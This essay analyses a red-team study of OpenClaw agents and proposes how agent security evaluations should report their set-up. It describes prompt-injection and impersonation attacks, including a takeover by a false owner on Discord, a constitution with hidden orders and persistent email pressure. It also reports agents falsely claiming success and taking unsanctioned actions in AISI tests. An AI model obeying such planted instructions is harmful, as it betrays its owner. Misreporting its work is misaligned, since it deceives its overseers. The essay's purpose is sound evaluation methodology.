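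His list of settings, however, mixes the researchers' choices with OpenClaw's defaults, which left the sandbox off and probably the shell open. The researchers were more careful than many users in putting each agent on its own virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files.

The criticism amounts to an argument with three premises:

- OpenClaw does not support the use that the researchers tested.
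- The researchers' own choices created the exposure.
- The study had no comparison system.

If these objections are right, the results are not evidence about OpenClaw itself. Steinberger makes the points about unsupported use and the researchers' choices in his post. The complaint about comparison comes from OpenClaw Report, an unsigned website that attributes it to the maintainers.

### A use that the maintainers did not support

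Steinberger writes that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent", and that people who share an agent share its tool access by design. The maintainers' guidance from the same month was broader and accepted a company agent shared by a team whose members trust one another. No version of the guidance recommended a set-up like the test's, in which twenty people were invited to attack an agent with shell access.

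Failures in an unsupported use still matter if owners use the software that way, and Steinberger gives good evidence that some do. He reports that companies run OpenClaw in production. He also says that most of the recent hardening addresses threats from multiple users that most owners never face, and that the maintainers did the work for those who do. Atlassian and other business partners pressed for better identity boundaries. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026), published the day after the paper, described recent releases as hardening the connections to services like Discord and making the default configuration safer. The maintainers probably would not have done this work unless some owners needed it.

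None of this shows how many owners give access to people they distrust rather than just to colleagues. Shapira and colleagues wanted their test to match what publicly deployed agents "will inevitably face", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A company's Slack channel may include a resentful employee, but not normally twenty researchers invited to spend two weeks trying to break the agents.

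This matters less for the study's stated aim of showing that certain failures exist. That aim requires only that an owner could plausibly create similar conditions, and approving another sender is an ordinary use of the product. The abstract's use of "realistic" is a further claim that the study alone doesn't support.

### What the researchers' choices caused

The owners created much of the exposure. They connected the agents to Discord servers that other people could use. They helped the agents open email accounts, which took considerable work, and set up a mail program and Moltbook access by hand. OpenClaw did not come with any of these accounts.

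OpenClaw Report singles out Moltbook as a known insecure configuration, but no attack in the eleven main cases reached an agent through it. Ash posted there, or tried to. Sudo, which Steinberger mentions first, also seems to have contributed little, since none of the case reports describes an action that clearly required it. Ash's own account could change its mail settings, memory files and background scripts without sudo.

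The main results therefore didn't depend on sudo, but keeping strangers off Discord would have prevented most of them. The important departure from the recommended set-up was letting strangers write to the agents, and the January advice on who should be able to do so was already clear enough to follow.

OpenClaw's design also contributed. The researchers chose to admit strangers, but the design, as Steinberger describes it, let everyone in the conversation share the agent's tools, including its mailbox.

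### What a comparison would add

OpenClaw Report suggests that the researchers should have tested a similar system, such as Claude Cowork. They didn't need to, because they did not claim that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors. In his talk, Steinberger described the underlying danger as the combination of private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. He called this inherent to agents, not specific to OpenClaw. If he is right, a competitor given the same access would probably have had some of the same failures, and the study would be relevant to other products too.

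Pirch and colleagues compared four agents, and all four leaked one user's session data to another. This only partly answers the objection, because one of the agents is OpenClaw and two others are based on it.

A more useful comparison would have kept OpenClaw and changed the settings. The result is easy to predict for attacks over Discord, because a working allowlist discards a stranger's message before the model receives it. It is much harder to predict for email, since an agent that answers its owner's mail has to read what strangers send.

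### Findings sorted by the departure they needed

The table below sorts the main findings by how the request reached the agent. The last column covers the case where the owner uses the same agent but lets nobody else write to it on Discord.

| Finding | How the request arrived | With only the owner on Discord |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn's answers broke off | A question in chat | Could still happen |
| Mail program reset, growing memory files, overloaded mail server | Email | Could still happen if the agent handles strangers' mail |
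| File requests to Doug and Mira | Apparently email | Could still happen if the agent handles strangers' mail |
| Scripts with no end condition | Discord | Could still happen if the owner makes the request |
| Constitution with hidden orders | Discord and an editable web page | Only if the owner adopts a page that others can edit |
| Two mailboxes disclosed, takeover by a false Chris, false alarm | Discord | Prevented, if the allowlist checks permanent IDs |

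Quinn's problem could have occurred in a set-up that followed OpenClaw's advice. Avery, a researcher, asked Quinn about a study of topics that a Chinese model avoids, and later about the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn gathered the information, but its replies stopped partway with the message "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues blame Moonshot AI, which trains and hosts Quinn's model. This is plausible because the error happened repeatedly on politically sensitive subjects, but the error message includes no explanation. The case concerns the choice of model, not the agent's privileges, so an owner who never shares the agent could have the same problem.

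The endless scripts are similar. A non-owner requested them to waste resources, but the request itself was innocent: keep a timestamp up to date and watch a file. An owner who asked for the same thing might well get two scripts that never stop, along with a message that the set-up is complete. False reports of success don't depend on strangers either. Ash announced that Natalie's secret was gone while the email was still in the mailbox, and a trusted owner could likewise act on a false report.

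Email is the strongest reason to think the study applies to ordinary use. Natalie first asked Ash by email to keep a secret, and the exchange ended with Ash resetting its mail program. Her requests that Doug and Mira remember every conversation also began in email. The paper does not state how her file requests arrived, but Doug and Mira discussed them after Andy had told them to check their mail. A Discord allowlist has no effect on a mailbox that the agent opens with a separate tool, and many people want a personal assistant specifically to handle their mail.

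A cautious owner would still have some protection, because the January advice about what an agent can touch could have led them to withhold the shell, or to let the agent summarise messages without acting on them. Most of these findings therefore involved more access than such an owner would have given, though not necessarily more than the defaults gave. Overloading the mail server, however, required no special access.

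The agents' record with email was also mixed. Ash refused Natalie's emailed request to forge a message, and Doug and Mira rejected Gabriele's email claiming to be Andy. Steinberger said in his talk that stronger models have become better at handling an isolated email or web page that the software marks as untrusted, but he accepted that repeated, unrestricted interaction can still create openings. Natalie's exchange with Ash was this kind of repeated interaction, since she kept pressing after it had offered her several alternatives.

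Shapira and colleagues sort their findings differently, by whether better engineering could fix the cause. They regard the constitution and the takeover by the false Chris as examples of a fundamental problem, because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. But both attacks, as carried out, needed a stranger on Discord, whom an allowlist of permanent IDs would have blocked. They trace the reset of Ash's mail program partly to a missing delete command. A developer could add that command in an afternoon, but a similar accident could happen to an owner who shares the agent with nobody. The reset is therefore more relevant than the takeover to someone deciding whether to let OpenClaw manage a personal mailbox, even though the takeover did more damage.

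## What an evaluation should report about its set-up

Steinberger and the researchers were still disputing the February study's settings months after the agents had run. A form completed at the time of the test would have settled most of the facts, even if the two sides still disagreed about what they implied. The form below has eight fields, each covering something that can change a result or determine which owners the result applies to.

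| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Versions | Software version, documentation version and date, any upgrade during the test |
| Settings | The default, recommended and tested value of each, with the reason for any departure |
| System access | Operating-system rights, credentials and reachable network destinations |
| Senders | Who could message the agent, by which channels, and how the software identified them |
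| Model | Model version, reasoning level, and which safeguards were on |
| Interventions | Each time a person repaired, restarted or corrected the agent |
| Outcomes | Every attempt, including refusals and failed attacks |
| Dependence | Which findings needed which departure |

### What each field is for

A configuration file usually lists only the settings that somebody changed. The rest take the defaults of the software release, so readers can't reconstruct the set-up without the version number. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software bugs. One report had used the official program for running the agent, and the other had used a custom one. The official program's version label had since changed, so it was hard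 to tell even which version the first report had used.

The name "OpenClaw" alone is also too vague to identify the system tested. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw and five products derived from it. Attempts to gain initial access succeeded in 18% of tests on OpenClaw, 64% on AutoClaw and none on MaxClaw.

An evaluation should report the version of the documentation it used separately from the software version, because the documentation may not match the software. Shapira and colleagues described OpenClaw's memory from the documentation for version 2026.2.9. One page said that the agent reads its recent daily logs when a session starts, but another page did not include the logs in its list of files that the model receives automatically. The researchers inferred that the agent loads the logs only because it is instructed to,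 but they could not confirm this from the source code.

For each setting, an evaluation should report the tested, default and recommended values. The result describes only the tested value, and the other two show which owners it applies to. The recommended value also needs a date, since OpenClaw's maintainers changed their advice soon after the February tests. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends publishing all of an agent's configuration files, because they steer its behaviour just as a prompt does.

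The fields on senders, system access and the model follow the priorities of OpenClaw's maintainers, who tell owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model last. An evaluation that does not report who can talk to the agent leaves out what the maintainers consider the main defence.

A record of interventions can change how readers interpret a result. An accident prompted the February test of endless conversations. Two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. Shapira and colleagues later found that a person had been stepping in every few messages and making the agents write more. Without that discovery, the agents would have appeared to be sustaining the loop on their own.

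*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates outcomes into what an agent attempted, what it technically completed, what complied with policy, and what somebody verified from outside. Ash's reset of its mail program shows why these distinctions are needed. Ash completed the reset, but its owner had not approved it and it did not delete the email.

### The form for *Agents of Chaos*

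The table compares the main settings with OpenClaw's defaults and advice as of 2 February, when the study began. Some defaults are uncertain because the surviving copies of the guidance come from other dates.

| Setting | Default | Advice | Tested value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Probably allowed without approval | Limit what the agent can touch | Unrestricted | Apparently to let agents install packages and run code |
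| Sudo | Not part of OpenClaw's defaults | Limit what the agent can touch | Available to some agents | None stated |
| OpenClaw's sandbox | Probably off | Limit what the agent can touch | Unknown, but each agent had its own virtual machine | To keep agents off personal machines |
| Senders on Discord | Unconfirmed for that date | Be deliberate about who can talk to the agent | Lab members and outside collaborators | To resemble public deployments |
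| Agent edits its own instructions | Allowed | Unconfirmed for that date | Allowed | None needed, since this was the default |

The paper's two versions supply much of the rest of the form, but with important gaps.

| Field | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Documentation for 2026.2.9, and an upgrade on 10 February | The software version before and after the upgrade |
| System access | Shell, Discord and email for each agent, and sudo for some | Which agents had sudo, a full list of credentials, any limit on outgoing connections |
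| Senders | Owners, other agents, researchers and anyone with an agent's email address | The allowlist and pairing settings on Discord |
| Model | Kimi K2.5 for four agents, Claude Opus 4.6 for two | Reasoning level, and any filters run by the model's provider |
| Interventions | Manual installations, repairs and restarts | How many there were, and which cases they affected |
| Outcomes | Eleven main cases and five mostly failed attacks | The total number of attempts |
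| Dependence | A general statement that the set-up departed from the recommendations | Which departure each finding needed |

The missing version number matters most for 10 February. According to the website, the takeover of Ash, the refused system broadcast and one of Quinn's broken-off answers all happened that day, as did the group's upgrade of OpenClaw. The paper does not specify which release was running during the takeover. The upgrade may have made no difference, since its reported purpose was to fix scheduled jobs, but a maintainer trying to reproduce the attack would want to know which release to use.

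The corrected version is less informative than the original in one respect. In the original set-up section, Shapira and colleagues explained that people had manually installed the software that gave agents access to a browser, mail and Moltbook. When talking to an agent didn't solve a problem, the group let coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor work directly on the agent's virtual machine. The corrected section adds the statement about OpenClaw's recommendations but omits this passage, although an appendix still describes Cursor's help with email.

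The assistants' work could have changed settings or left files behind that later affected a case. The paper gives no sign that this happened, but a dated list of repairs would let readers check.

### Separating open messaging from broad privileges

Even with a complete form, a reader couldn't tell which departure caused a failure. To find out, an evaluator has to change the departures separately. The February owners admitted strangers and also gave the agents broad access, so an experiment should test all four combinations of allowing or not allowing each.

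| | Broad privileges | Limited privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Open messaging | Anyone on the Discord server can write, and the agent has a shell and every tool | Anyone on the server can write, but the agent can only read and answer mail |
| Restricted messaging | Only the owner can write on Discord, and the agent has a shell and every tool | Only the owner can write on Discord, and the agent can only read and answer mail |

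The model and software version stay the same throughout. Outsiders can email the agent in every arm, because otherwise a working allowlist would block every attack and there would be nothing to measure in the restricted arms. In each trial, an outsider might try to obtain a bank account number planted in the mailbox through any channel open in that arm.

Suppose the agent discloses the number in 50% of trials in both arms with open messaging and 25% in both arms with restricted messaging. Open messaging would then account for the difference, and removing the shell would not have reduced disclosure of this particular secret. If instead the rate is 50% with open messaging and broad privileges and 25% in the other three arms, open messaging and broad privileges raise the rate only in combination. An attack that needs the shell would give a different pattern, because an agent with limited privileges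 may try to run a command and fail. The evaluator should therefore count attempted actions separately from completed ones.

The number of trials depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. For failure rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual formula for the number of trials in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For rates of 50% and 25%, the average is 37.5%, and the formula gives (1.34 + 0.56)² / 0.0625, or about 58 trials per arm and 232 across the four arms. Telling 50% from 40% would take 388 trials per arm. Showing that the two departures matter only in combination, as in the second pattern above, would take roughly 100 per arm, because the estimate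 then includes the random variation of all four arms.

These figures assume independent trials, so each trial has to start from the same saved copy of the agent's machine and memory. Agents also must not share information between trials. After Doug warned Mira about Natalie's file requests, for example, any further request to Mira would also have tested the effect of the warning.

Scripts can produce 232 comparable trials more easily than twenty people improvising for two weeks, but people are more inventive, so it makes sense to use both in turn. People first look for attacks that work, as Shapira and colleagues did, and an automated test then runs those attacks in all four arms. The automated test should include new wordings and targets, because a request that someone has already adjusted until it worked will give an inflated success rate.

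### Fourteen refusals

The February study's longest run of refusals is too short to establish a low failure rate. An agent rejected more than 14 variants of Sam's false claims of authority. In exactly 14 independent trials with the same failure rate p, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 19%. Fourteen refusals would therefore rule out only failure rates above about 19%, with 95% confidence.

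An agent must refuse 59 times in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 times to bring it below 1%. MaxClaw's perfect result in the comparison of OpenClaw variants has the same weakness. The published percentages for initial access are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests 11 tests. Zero failures in 11 independent tests would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%.

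Sam's attempts were also not independent. When he put the instructions in an image, the agent recognised it as a variant of his earlier text, so it was partly reacting to the earlier attempt. Fourteen similar requests from one person in one day are weaker evidence than fourteen independent trials, and possibly not much better than two or three.

Negev used what he learned from Ash's refusals to reword the constitution, so the dependence between his attempts helped him. The failure rate was about 50% per request but 100% per goal. An owner facing a persistent attacker needs the per-goal rate, so an evaluation should report how many goals the testers achieved and how many attempts each one took.

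### Reporting practice in other evaluations

Security certification has long tied a result to a specific set-up. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the vendor writes a security target, a document that identifies the product version, the security functions under test and the assumptions about where and by whom the product will be used. The certificate applies to the evaluated configuration, and the accompanying guidance explains how to reproduce it. An administrator who enables a feature outside that configuration can't rely on the certificate for that feature. Vendors have an incentive to choose a configuration narrower than the one their customers use, and the form's default column would reveal that difference.

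The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states when it has switched a model's safeguards off. During its cyber tests in July 2026, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, with the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse disabled.

The institute also disclosed choices of its own that may have contributed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute's technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards, the decision to give the agents internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what was forbidden. Readers can therefore tell that the agents did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet, and that the tests do not show how often the models would behave this way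 with their usual safeguards on.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that seven models took part and that both of Sol's actions occurred in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos. To compare the models, a reader would need to know how many runs each one had. The article adds that agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so the 122 runs may not have been fully independent. AISI's summary describes one challenge run 122 times, but its technical paper, as quoted by Willison, refers to two challenges.

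ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, provides the clearest evidence that the software around a model can change its score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness (the program that runs the model through the test), which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

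OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed its conversations. The results are test scores, not failure rates, but an agent that remembers more of its earlier reasoning might also keep a planted instruction for longer or recognise a repeated attack sooner.

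ARC Prize labelled both results, but news coverage sometimes left the labels out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. Evaluators can make such mistakes less likely by stating the decisive setting in the same sentence as the number. The abstract of the February study, for example, could have stated that the owners let strangers message agents with shell access.

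Research papers on agents generally disclose less than papers on simpler tests. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* gave eight agent benchmarks an average disclosure score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks that don't involve agents. The audit is small and doesn't estimate how high a score is realistic.

Several proposed standards would improve this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires evaluators to state the model's tools, supporting software and resource limits. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) has a disclosure card with entries for the sandbox, file and network access, retries and logs. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), evaluators commit in advance to what they will report, then record the settings actually used, along with failures and retries.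 Committing in advance would have been especially useful in February, when the researchers chose which attempts to write up after seeing the results.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* comes closest to covering what an evaluation of a shared agent should report. It requires evaluators to report credentials, network access, how often people intervened, and whether the test affected other people. But its six requirements don't include who could send the agent instructions or what the vendor recommended, which were the two main points of dispute over *Agents of Chaos*.

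### What fuller reporting costs

Longer reports take time to write, and many people won't read them. Most of the form can go in an appendix, and software can produce part of it. An evaluator using OpenClaw could publish the main configuration file with the secrets removed and attach the output of its security audit command, which would also show whether the vendor's own tool would have warned the owner. According to OpenClaw, the audit reports ordinary defaults for several agents only as information, but raises a warning when it finds signs of a trust boundary, such as a configuration that seems to serve people who may not trust each other. Someone would still have to log human interventions by hand, which is tedious during a two-week experiment.

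Disclosure can help attackers if the system is still running. They could use a list of an agent's credentials and permitted senders to choose which account to steal. The evaluator can publish the type of each credential without its value, describe senders by role, and withhold the exact wording of an attack until the vendor has fixed the flaw. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly subjects the archiving of action logs to privacy and security limits. Publishing the settings of a laboratory system that no longer exists, like most of the February set-up, carries little risk. The conversation logs are more sensitive because they contain real people's names and messages.

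A vendor can use the form to dismiss findings, and this is the hardest drawback to avoid. If the guidance is strict enough, almost every test will depart from it somewhere, and the maintainers can then close the report as unsupported use. OpenClaw's list of reports that it closes without action shows how easily this could happen. A vendor could also tighten its guidance after a damaging study and cite the new version against the study.

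Dated guidance prevents that last move, and the other columns limit the earlier ones. If the tested value is also the default, the vendor can't attribute the exposure to an unusual choice by the researchers. If it differs from the default, the dependence field should show whether the failure required that difference. By that standard, Steinberger's complaint about letting strangers give orders is much stronger than his complaint about sudo.

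Vendors could also make the recommended column easier to fill in. Steinberger advises that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, that an agent in a group chat should be sandboxed, and that a team's agent should know only what the team may know. If the maintainers published a configuration file for each of these uses, an evaluator could run the same attacks under both that configuration and the defaults. A vendor would find it hard to dismiss a failure under its own recommended configuration as misuse.
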